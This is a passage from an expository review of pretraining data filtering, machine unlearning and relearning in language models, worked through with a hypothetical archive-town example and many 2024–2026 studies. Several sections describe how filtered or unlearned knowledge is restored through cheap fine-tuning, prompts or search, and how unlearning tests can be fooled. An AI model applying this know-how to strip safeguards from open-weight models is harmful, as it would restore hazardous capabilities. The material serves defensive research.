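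In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such exclusions. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with several filters. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The widest removed all viral proteins and any other proteins with very similar sequences. Removing the similar proteins is like deleting the distances along with the documents that name the town. This is possible for proteins because software can measure how similar two sequences are, but nobody has a comparable measure of how strongly one sentence implies another.

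Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as it did for medicine. Unfiltered models improved considerably from the smallest size to the largest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without any viral proteins improved only 36% as much, although the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

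The labels came from a database rather than a classifier, so missed examples are unlikely to account for that 36%. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as all others, and the models probably learned some of it from the rest of the data. The loss also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, a single family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. On the mutation tests, some families showed almost no loss. A developer worried about one virus can't assume that the average applies to it.

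Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost ability by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences, which took about $80 of computing time even for the largest model. They estimate that one run of the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' language models would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for medicine. So it isn't yet clear whether filtering becomes easier or harder to undo, relative to the cost of training, as models grow.

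### A model without names

The broadest filter of this kind removes names from the whole corpus. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) wanted models to rely on the documents they are given rather than on memory. They used software to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities, and replaced each with a placeholder such as PERSON184, but left dates and quantities in place. The same name gets the same placeholder throughout a document, so the text still makes sense, but the numbering restarts with each document.

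This lowered the score of a model with 1.7 billion weights on LAMA, a test of recalled facts, from 34.7% to 3.9%. The model became better at using facts it could look up. When a search engine supplied Wikipedia passages, it answered 63.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same text with the names left in.

For the archive, this would leave almost all of the corpus's sentences but very little information about the town. The 200 documents would no longer name the town, and the distances would be useless because the cities would be unnamed too. A document would place the archive 40 kilometres from a city identified only by a placeholder, and no other document would use the same placeholder for that city.

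But the software missed 10% to 13% of names, according to a manual check of 50 documents. If each of the 200 documents names the town once, the software would miss the name in 20 to 26 of them. Cohen and colleagues add that the software is more likely to miss rare names. A small town's name is probably rare. They argue that the missed names carry only a small part of what a model would otherwise learn. That is reasonable for a test about many entities, but it doesn't help a developer who has one fact to hide. Descriptions can also identify something without naming it, as "the 44th president" does.

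Part of the fall in the LAMA score may come from the test itself. The researchers' standard procedure also masks the names in the questions, and a question about where PERSON1 was born can't be answered. Someone who had the weights could leave the names in, so the score for masked questions doesn't show how much they could recover.

### What developers disclose

By 2025, several leading developers had said publicly that they filter hazardous material out of pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements and found that none gave precise details of what the developers removed, how much they removed, what method they used or how they judged the result. OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model is typical. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the card that it had reused existing filters to screen the data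 for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, disclosed more when it released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It removed cybersecurity-related data from the corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skill. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The filtered model still did better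 than Moonshot's previous one.

Comparing a model with an unfiltered version of itself is the right way to measure a filter's effect, but few developers publish the results. Here the effect was modest. Filtering doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still completed 81% of the tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining skill came from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary programming material, which teaches much of what an attacker needs.

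Kyle O'Brien, who led the 2025 filtering study, called Moonshot's results weak in his series of posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026). He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and that his own study was too optimistic. In 2025 he thought that an attacker who already had the missing text would gain little from a model that could read it. He no longer finds that argument convincing, having seen how much AI agents speed up his own programming even though he already knows how to program. He thinks filtering may work for a time, but that developers of open-weight models need methods that also prevent a model from learning the missing knowledge later or using it when it appears in a prompt.

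## Unlearning after training

A developer may discover the 200 archive documents only after training a model on them. Retraining from scratch on the retained corpus would produce the reference model, but for a large model this can take about as much compute as the first training run. Unlearning methods change the existing weights instead, and are meant to produce a similar result with much less compute.

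### Two aims under one name

Some researchers want the changed model to match the reference model, while others want it to stop showing certain knowledge, whether or not the reference model would show it. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the first aim, but they describe many methods that pursue the second. These include lowering the probability of particular answers, scrambling the model's internal activity when a topic comes up, overwriting a fact with a different one, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output without changing the weights.

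Many tests don't distinguish between the two aims. TOFU, a widely used set of 4,000 questions about invented authors, was designed for the first aim and compares the changed model with one that never trained on some of those authors. But several later studies skipped this comparison and counted any failure to give the original answer as a success. WMDP, which includes the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filter, measures only how far accuracy falls. A model can do well on such tests just by refusing to answer, and Yoon and colleagues cite many studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge.

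### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let W_R be the weights that the pipeline produces from the retained corpus alone, and W_U the weights after training on everything and then unlearning the excluded documents. Both are random, because training is. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the two to have identical distributions. For every set S of possible weight files,

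Pr[W_U ∈ S] = Pr[W_R ∈ S].

This is exact unlearning. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced a looser version that borrows its inequalities from differential privacy. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every S,

Pr[W_U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[W_R ∈ S] + δ,
Pr[W_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[W_U ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε covers all the excluded documents together, so it doesn't grow with their number as it does under group privacy.

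The second inequality rules out forgetting too much. Suppose the reference model can use the distances to name the archive's town 30% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model must name the town between 27% and 33% of the time, so a model that never names it does not meet the definition.

Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to skills. In their example, a model that got better at mathematics by training on another company's solutions must lose that improvement unless the reference model would have gained it from other data. A method designed to keep the improvement may be useful, but it isn't unlearning in the strict sense. Unlearning data that an attacker planted to make a model misbehave should also remove the misbehaviour, but Yoon and colleagues report that existing methods often fail to do this.

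One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that researchers can use a substitute, such as the last copy saved before the documents entered training, as long as they explain what it represents. Yoon and colleagues would also accept a qualified term such as "data unlearning" with a definite guarantee.

### Retraining only part of the system

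Bourtoule and colleagues achieve exact unlearning by limiting in advance what each document can affect. Their method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. Split the training data into shards, so that each document is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
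4. To delete a document, take the model for its shard, go back to the last copy saved before the document's slice, and retrain from there without it.

The other models were not trained on the document, so they don't need retraining. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

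SISA performed much worse on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. It was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy (how often the correct answer was among the model's top five) fell by 19 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting every model from one already trained on other images reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee doesn't cover anything in that earlier training.

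SISA would save almost no retraining on the archive. If the 200 documents fall randomly into 20 shards, the chance that even one shard contains none of them is about 0.07%, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Putting all the documents in one shard would require finding them before training.

The proof also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the exact guarantee can fail if deletion requests depend on what earlier models revealed. Those models may reveal how the data was split into shards. If the requests then depend on the split, the data left in the shards no longer looks like a fresh random split. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing each shard independently.

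The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes SISA as rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline and far more storage. SISA also doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. The removable modules described earlier also aim to isolate data, but they share most of the network, so they lack SISA's exact guarantee.

### Certified removal and its limits

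For some simple models, a developer can estimate the effect of deleting training data without retraining. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss, a measure of the model's error. If the loss is convex, it is shaped like a bowl, and with suitable regularisation it has a single lowest point. Deleting data moves that point, and the developer can estimate its new position from the slope and curvature of the loss.

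*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the formula for the update as

w_new = w − H⁻¹ · g,

where w stands for the trained weights, g is the slope of the average loss on the retained data at w, and H is the curvature there. Take a model with a single weight, whose loss on a number x is ½(w − x)². Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, it settles at their average, 4. To delete the 10, calculate the slope on the other three numbers, which is the average of 4 − 1, 4 − 2 and 4 − 3, or 2. The curvature is 1, so the new weight is 4 − 2/1 = 2, exactly the average of 1, 2 and 3.

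The step is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In the models that Guo and colleagues studied, such as logistic regression, it is only approximate. They prove an upper bound on the remaining error and add enough random noise during training to mask it, which gives a removal guarantee with parameters ε and δ.

A large neural network's loss has many low points. A network retrained without the excluded documents might settle in a different one, and the slope and curvature at the current weights give no information about that. In some directions the curvature may be zero or negative, so the formula can produce an enormous step or one in the wrong direction. Later researchers added a constant λ to the curvature, which stabilizes the step but doesn't remove the other low points. Bourtoule and colleagues add that every training update depends on all the earlier ones, so a document's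 influence spreads through the rest of the run.

Researchers have begun to prove guarantees without convexity. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes methods that combine noisy fine-tuning with altered gradients. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of such methods. One of them, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier copy of the weights and continues training on the retained data. Its formal analysis covers only training on the entire dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that learn one task after another, and finds that certified deletion trades off against remembering earlier tasks. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, conclude that guarantees for convex models don't transfer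 to full language models.

### Why the order of training matters

Most unlearning methods for language models have no such guarantee. To save time, they calculate gradients only on the documents to be forgotten and ignore the retained corpus, which may contain trillions of tokens. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call these methods local and prove a limit on what they can do. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the documents to be forgotten.

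Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets, one in the order A then B and the other in the order B then A, and end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent. Let X be the matrix of those examples and y their correct answers. One step changes the weights θ to

θ + η · (2/k) · Xᵀ(Xθ − y),

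where η is the step size. When one model's step is subtracted from the other's, y cancels. If Δ₀ is the difference between the models at the start, the difference after t steps is therefore

Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · XᵀX.

The part of the difference that affects predictions on the examples grows at every step. If it grows by 10% per step, a gap of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. Yu and colleagues prove that the models' predictions on new data also move apart exponentially. Eventually the predictions are so far apart that at most one model can be close to the retrained one. A method that doesn't know the order of training can't correct for this.

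The theorem is weaker than it sounds because gradient ascent on squared error has no natural stopping point. With enough steps, it takes almost any linear model far from the retrained one, regardless of training order. Developers therefore stop early, so the more important question is whether training order already matters after a few steps. Yu and colleagues tested this on language models.

The researchers fine-tuned five models of about 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages. Three stages, which covered instruction following, facts about TOFU's invented authors, and mathematics, always came in the same order. The fourth, which they would later unlearn, came first, second, third or last. Removing it leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model should match the same reference after unlearning.

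The versions diverged within a few steps under all three local unlearning methods tested. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. Even some pairs with nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the unwanted training stage had come last.

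The order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model on two wordings of the same answer, using six different orders, and then unlearned one wording. The other wording also became unlikely in only two of the six cases.

One paper concludes that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the data to be forgotten, it works without knowing the training history, and it matches retraining without that data. This result applies to a developer who downloads a model someone else trained and has only the 200 archive documents. It does not apply to SISA, which prepares for deletion during training, or to certified methods that use the retained data.

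### Removing the facts that imply the target

A method that matched the reference perfectly would still leave a model able to work out the town from the distances. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a goal that addresses this. Let K be the facts that a model knows, and Ω(K) everything that follows from them by a given list of rules. A method that removes the facts U deeply unlearns the target fact k if

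k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U),

so that k no longer follows from what is left.

They illustrate this with an invented family. Extending their example slightly, suppose a model knows five facts:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Xavier's child is Wyatt.
4. Camila's husband is Xavier.
5. Xavier's wife is Camila.

The target is fact 1. One rule is that if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers. This ignores stepchildren, but a probable answer may be enough for an attacker. Facts 2 and 3 also imply each other, as do facts 4 and 5.

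Removing only fact 1 doesn't work, because facts 2 and 4 imply it. Removing fact 4 as well doesn't help, because fact 5 implies fact 4. The developer has to remove either facts 1, 4 and 5, so that the model forgets the marriage, or facts 1, 2 and 3, so that it forgets who Wyatt's father is. Both sets are minimal, meaning that putting back any one fact would make fact 1 deducible again.

Wu and colleagues find such sets by listing every combination of facts that implies the target and removing one fact from each. They repeat this for each fact they remove, then restore any that didn't need to be removed. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so they make the choices at random and run the search many times.

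Researchers fine-tuned four models, the largest with eight billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. A list of 48 rules connected the relationships, and deeply unlearning one fact could require removing more than ten others. The researchers then used four unlearning methods to try to make each model forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They measured how much of a minimal set of facts needed for deep unlearning each method removed, and how many of the other facts remained.

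No method reached 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent on a model with seven billion weights did best, keeping 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of a minimal set. Forgetting a single relationship therefore also removed roughly 160 of the 700 facts. Removing only the target did little damage to the other facts. The 80% standard is generous, because the target can still be deduced if a method removes all but one of the facts in a minimal set and nothing else.

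Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of rules for deriving one fact from others, so Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search the model itself for chains of facts that imply the target. To make a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, they start by prompting it for facts about Ron. They add related names that they can detect in its internal activity but not in its answer, then repeat the process for each name until a chain of facts reaches Ginny. One chain is that Arthur is the father of both. A second language model checks whether each chain implies the target, and the researchers discard chains containing any fact for which the first model's confidence is low.

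They then choose which facts to remove by solving a minimum-cut problem. If the facts are pipes between two points, a cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops all flow. Removing a fact carries a penalty, which is higher if the model is more confident of it, and the minimum cut is the cut with the lowest total penalty. This search took 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, and 158 seconds on Gemma 4, with 31 billion.

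For 100 facts about the Harry Potter books, the method greatly reduced the number of facts to be removed. The table gives the results with gradient ascent. A path score of 1 means the model got at least one fact wrong in every chain leading to a target.

| What the researchers removed | Facts, Qwen | Path score, Qwen | Nearby answers unchanged, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Path score, Gemma | Nearby answers unchanged, Gemma |
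|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.80 | 88.5% | 100 | 0.55 | 88.8% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.93 | 74.5% | 232 | 0.69 | 90.5% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.96 | 70.7% | 639 | 1.00 | 0% |

Gemma's perfect score in the last row is meaningless because unlearning ruined the model, whose score on a general reasoning test also fell to zero. On Qwen, the minimum cut preserved only slightly more nearby knowledge than removing everything did. A different unlearning method, which also trained the model on facts it should keep, did better, with a path score of 0.88 and 89.1% of nearby answers unchanged.

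Part of the improvement came from more training examples. When Wang and colleagues gave the targets-only version 236 examples too, its path score on Qwen rose from 0.80 to 0.87, more than half the way to 0.93. The score also depends on answers to multiple-choice questions, so a fact counts as removed even if the model still holds it but no longer reveals it in its answers.

The search found at least one valid chain for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, although a map of the books' facts contained chains for every target. Forgetting also became harder as the number of targets grew. Qwen's path score, averaged over five unlearning methods, fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

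This search would probably fail on the archive. Each chain runs from the archive through one city to the town, and a single distance doesn't determine the town's location, so the second model would reject every chain, although three of them together identify the town.

### What an auditor can check

Suppose the developer says the model has unlearned the 200 documents and submits the weights for inspection. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different datasets can produce the same model. The same weights might therefore come from training with or without the documents, so closeness to a retrained model doesn't prove that anything was removed. They conclude that an auditor can only check which procedure the developer ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* also describes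 definitions based on a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed.

An auditor who can run the unlearning procedure many times can at least catch a false guarantee. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' method, the auditor sets aside some batches of data, adds a random half of them to the training set, and uses the developer's procedure to train a model and then unlearn the added batches. The reference model is the same whichever half the auditor chose, so after good unlearning it should be hard to guess which batches were added.

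With two batches and a δ of zero, the model must be within a factor of e^ε of the reference in either case, so the two cases are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. An auditor can then guess correctly with a probability of at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). If the auditor is right 90% of the time over very many runs, e^(2ε) must be at least 9, and ε at least 1.1. An audit with more batches can prove a much higher lower bound on ε.

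Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited several unlearning methods on small photographs and on text by Shakespeare. For two methods with proven guarantees, the lower bounds on ε were very small and consistent with those guarantees. For methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and further training on the retained data, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

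The audit can refute a claim but can't prove one, since a better auditor might have guessed more accurately. It also requires many complete runs of training and unlearning, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) want the provider to give users evidence of deletion, using the average difference between the log-probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to a text. If this gap is large for the deleted data and small for the retained data, the provider can show that unlearning affected the right texts. They compared eleven methods on this measure, forgetting, retaining other knowledge, and hiding from outsiders which data the provider had deleted, and none did well on all four.

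The proposed remedy is to train the unlearned model further until the gap is large. This weakens the evidence, because the provider has trained the model to produce that evidence. The system users reach also still uses the original model to write drafts, and rejects those where the gap is too large. The deleted data therefore still influence the system, even if the provider's evidence looks perfect.

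Yang and Yeung studied what an auditor can learn without a reference model. They taught invented facts to nine small language models, used various methods to make the models unlearn some of the facts, and built reference models to check the results. In 45 test cases, comparing a model with its reference only on the wordings used in training was misleading. Models that did well on this comparison still assigned about 17 times as much probability to new wordings of the facts as a model that had never learned them.

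A certificate based on fixed thresholds did no better. The reference model passed in only one of the 45 cases, mostly because the thresholds were too strict for even the original model to meet.

A simpler test worked well as a first check. It compares the model's probabilities for the forgotten facts, in new wordings, with its probabilities for similar facts it never learned. If the forgotten facts are significantly more probable, some knowledge remains. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. For a single fact such as the town, the lowest possible p-value with n comparison facts is 1/(n + 1), so reaching the usual 5% level takes at least 19. Passing the test doesn't prove removal, however. In 12 of the 45 cases, a model that Yang and Yeung built to hide its answers passed every check based on outputs alone, although it still had the knowledge.

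They also prove that no such test can work in general if the retained data may imply the fact. An auditor who sees an unlearned model name the archive's town 30% of the time can't tell whether it still retains information from the 200 documents, which would mean the unlearning failed, or infers the town from the distances, in which case it matches its reference. TOFU has this problem because a model can partly guess the answers about the deleted authors from the style of the others. The test rejected every unlearned model on TOFU.

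Yang and Yeung can often detect when a fact is of this kind. They put the supporting documents into the prompt of a model that never learned the fact and measure how probable the answer becomes. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much the reference model could infer. An auditor doing the same for the archive would first have to find the distances in the corpus and realise that they reveal the town.

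## Knowledge put back after training

A developer could delete both the 200 archive documents and the distances, and publish a model whose weights contain no information about the town. A user could then type the town's name into a prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or train it on a copy of one of the deleted documents. None of this would violate the guarantee. Noninterference compares the model with the reference model on the same prompt, and a reference model given the town's name in its prompt can repeat it too. The limit on mutual information applies only to the weights as released.

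### Facts supplied in a prompt

Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that because of this ability, even perfect unlearning can't stop people from using a model for a forbidden purpose. They don't address deletion for privacy, the original purpose of unlearning.

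In their example, a model knows six basic properties: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that nobody can use the model to reason about tigers. A user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If the developer also removes "big" and "striped", the model can no longer reason about zebras.

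At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on tigers, so better unlearning would not solve this problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used dangerous passages well when the prompt contained them. A model can learn a fact better from a prompt than from training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used invented facts about celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or put them all in its prompt. Then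 they gave it descriptions and tested which of four names it gave the highest probability.

The model was nearly always right when the facts were in its prompt, but nearly always wrong, and so worse than guessing, after fine-tuning on them. The training data gave some celebrities' names only before their descriptions and others in both orders, and the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to write after a description. Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. Fine-tuning matched prompting when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from the facts and added these inferences to the training data.

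In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, GPT-3.5 learned more from training than from its prompt. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' prompts stated each fact, while GPT-3.5 had to combine many noisy measurements. A prompt that names the archive's town would therefore work immediately, but one that contains only distances might not.

A model with a search tool can look for the missing text itself, so the user doesn't need to have it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no direct test of how well large models can make up for missing knowledge of a field by searching. Human experts find answers in their own field more effectively than other people do, so a model that lacks the knowledge may also search less well.

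How much prompts and search tools matter depends on what the developer wants to keep out. If it is a single fact, such as the town where the archive is, a user who can type the town's name already knows the fact, so the model adds nothing. If a search engine can find the town, the user could have run the search without the model. If the developer wants to keep out a whole field, a person may have the textbooks but be unable to understand them. A model that can read and apply them is then useful even if it learned nothing about the field in training.

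### Counting the updates

Further training puts the knowledge into the weights, so the user no longer has to supply it each time. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and developers can only hope to make this burdensome enough.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the relearning cost as a number of updates. Suppose someone has a dataset that teaches the missing knowledge, and let L(θ) be the average loss on it of a model with weights θ. A retraining method A specifies which weights may change, how to calculate each update and how to choose the batches. If θ₀ stands for the released weights and θₜ for the weights after t updates, then

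τ(θ₀; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε,

where ε is the loss to be reached and E is the average over any randomness in the method. If the average loss first falls to ε after 400 updates, the relearning cost is 400. The same model can have a different cost with another method, dataset or target loss. Many experiments count tokens instead of updates.

To certify that relearning is slow, a developer would have to prove a lower bound on τ. Zero mutual information may seem a natural basis for one, and it does guarantee something about relearning. Let F be the target fact, D′ the new training data and θ′ the retrained weights. If nothing else in the retraining depends on the fact, then

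I(F; θ′) ≤ I(F; θ₀) + I(F; D′ | θ₀).

When the first term on the right is zero, anything the retrained model reveals about the fact must come from the new data, alone or combined with the released weights. For example, further training on cookery books will not make the archive model reveal the town.

The inequality doesn't limit how quickly the model can learn from the right data. Rosati and colleagues prove that when the mutual information is zero, a lower bound that depends only on mutual information and holds for every model can't exceed one update. Their proof uses a model with a single weight.

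Suppose each question is a number x, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the right answer is the same number. The model answers a·x, where a is its weight. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it answers 0 to every question, and its answers contain no information about the right ones. The loss is

½(ax − x)² = ½(a − 1)²,

since x² is always 1. At a = 0, the loss is ½ and the gradient is a − 1 = −1. One update with a step size of 1 changes the weight to 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model then answers every question correctly.

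The developer could have set the weight to zero without looking at any data, so the model also has zero mutual information with any excluded documents. A bound based only on mutual information must be the same for every model where that value is zero. One update is enough to put the knowledge back into this model, so the bound can't be higher than one update for any of them.

This model learns quickly because it only has to start copying the answer already in its input. The archive model is in a similar position because it can already write the names of all 1,000 towns.

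A model with one weight is enough to show that the absence of information doesn't by itself prove relearning will be slow, but it can't show how quickly a filtered language model would relearn biology. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow retraining in practice, but when they retrained the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, the measured advantage of filtering was not robust.

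### Training against the excluded documents

During pretraining, developers can make excluded knowledge harder for a model to relearn later, though no theorem guarantees the result. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed Rathi and Radford in trying to keep medical knowledge out of models, which had 113 million to about one billion weights. They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. To suppress medical knowledge, they also took one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps, using removed documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus. This made the model worse at predicting those documents.

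To measure how hard the removed knowledge was to relearn, they fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the number of tokens this took. For the models in the unlearning column, they filtered documents before training and applied an unlearning method called RMU afterwards.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
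|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest model size, suppression made relearning take about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. If a medical paper has about 7,000 tokens, that means roughly 300 papers instead of 15. The side effects were fairly small. The largest suppressed model's loss was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's on ordinary web text and 0.59 higher on biology questions, compared with 0.44 higher on biology questions for document filtering alone.

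A model's performance on medicine before fine-tuning poorly predicted how many tokens it needed to relearn the subject. At the largest size, the model with unlearning had a higher loss on medical questions than the suppressed model but needed only about a fourteenth as many tokens to relearn. In another test, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the same running averages of past gradients. For the smallest model, this raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47 and ruined its performance on biology, yet relearning took about the same number of tokens.

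The amounts of text needed were still small. Every model reached the target, and the largest needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text, only 0.010% of the text it was pretrained on. The smallest suppressed model needed less text but a larger share, about 0.017%. Marosi and Antal likewise found that learning a withheld skill takes proportionally fewer resources as a model improves.

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they used weaker suppression at the largest size to limit the damage to other subjects. When they continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the target, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

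The advantage of token filtering over document filtering also varies between studies. Relearning took nearly nine times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, and about twice as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. A developer can't assume that either ratio, or the 20-fold gain from suppression, would hold for another model or subject.

Suppression also gives up noninterference, because the excluded documents now affect the weights. For the archive, training the model away from the 200 documents could backfire, because the model might give the right town an unusually low probability, and anyone who compared the probabilities of all 1,000 towns could then identify it. The risk is smaller when suppressing a whole field, since knowing that a model is bad at medicine doesn't tell anyone how to treat a patient.

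### What a certificate would have to assume

To prove that relearning is slow, a developer must first specify what the person retraining the model can do. Rosati and colleagues require the bound on relearning speed to hold for every retraining method in a named family, so the fastest method in that family determines the bound. If the person can also alter the model before retraining, the bound must cover the altered versions too. Because the model changes as it learns, the proof must limit progress throughout the run, and measurements of the released weights alone aren't enough.

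The bound may also depend on what the person knows. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a way to change a model's weights that provably slows standard training methods without changing the model's answers. The guarantee applies when nobody is trying to defeat the protection, so it could help prevent accidental misuse. They also prove that someone who knows enough can restore fast learning, though doing so increases the model's size linearly.

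Developers can easily overestimate how well a safeguard resists a skilled person. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim that the safeguards they add after pretraining can resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers tested such safeguards, even the best withstood only several hundred training steps.

A certificate must also assume a limit on the person's resources. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* excludes anyone who can afford to train a model from scratch, since such a person doesn't need the released weights, and anyone who can distil the released model into a new one. A limit on the number of updates may not be much of a barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

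Access to data may matter more. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good training text to be the main obstacle, but Casper and colleagues think it's unclear how much of an obstacle this is. A developer could assume that the person has only a certain amount of relevant text, but can't check this after publishing the weights. For the archive, the developer would have to assume that nobody with the weights also has a document that names the town or helps to locate it. If that is true, the relearning cost doesn't matter, because the model would have nothing to learn the town from.
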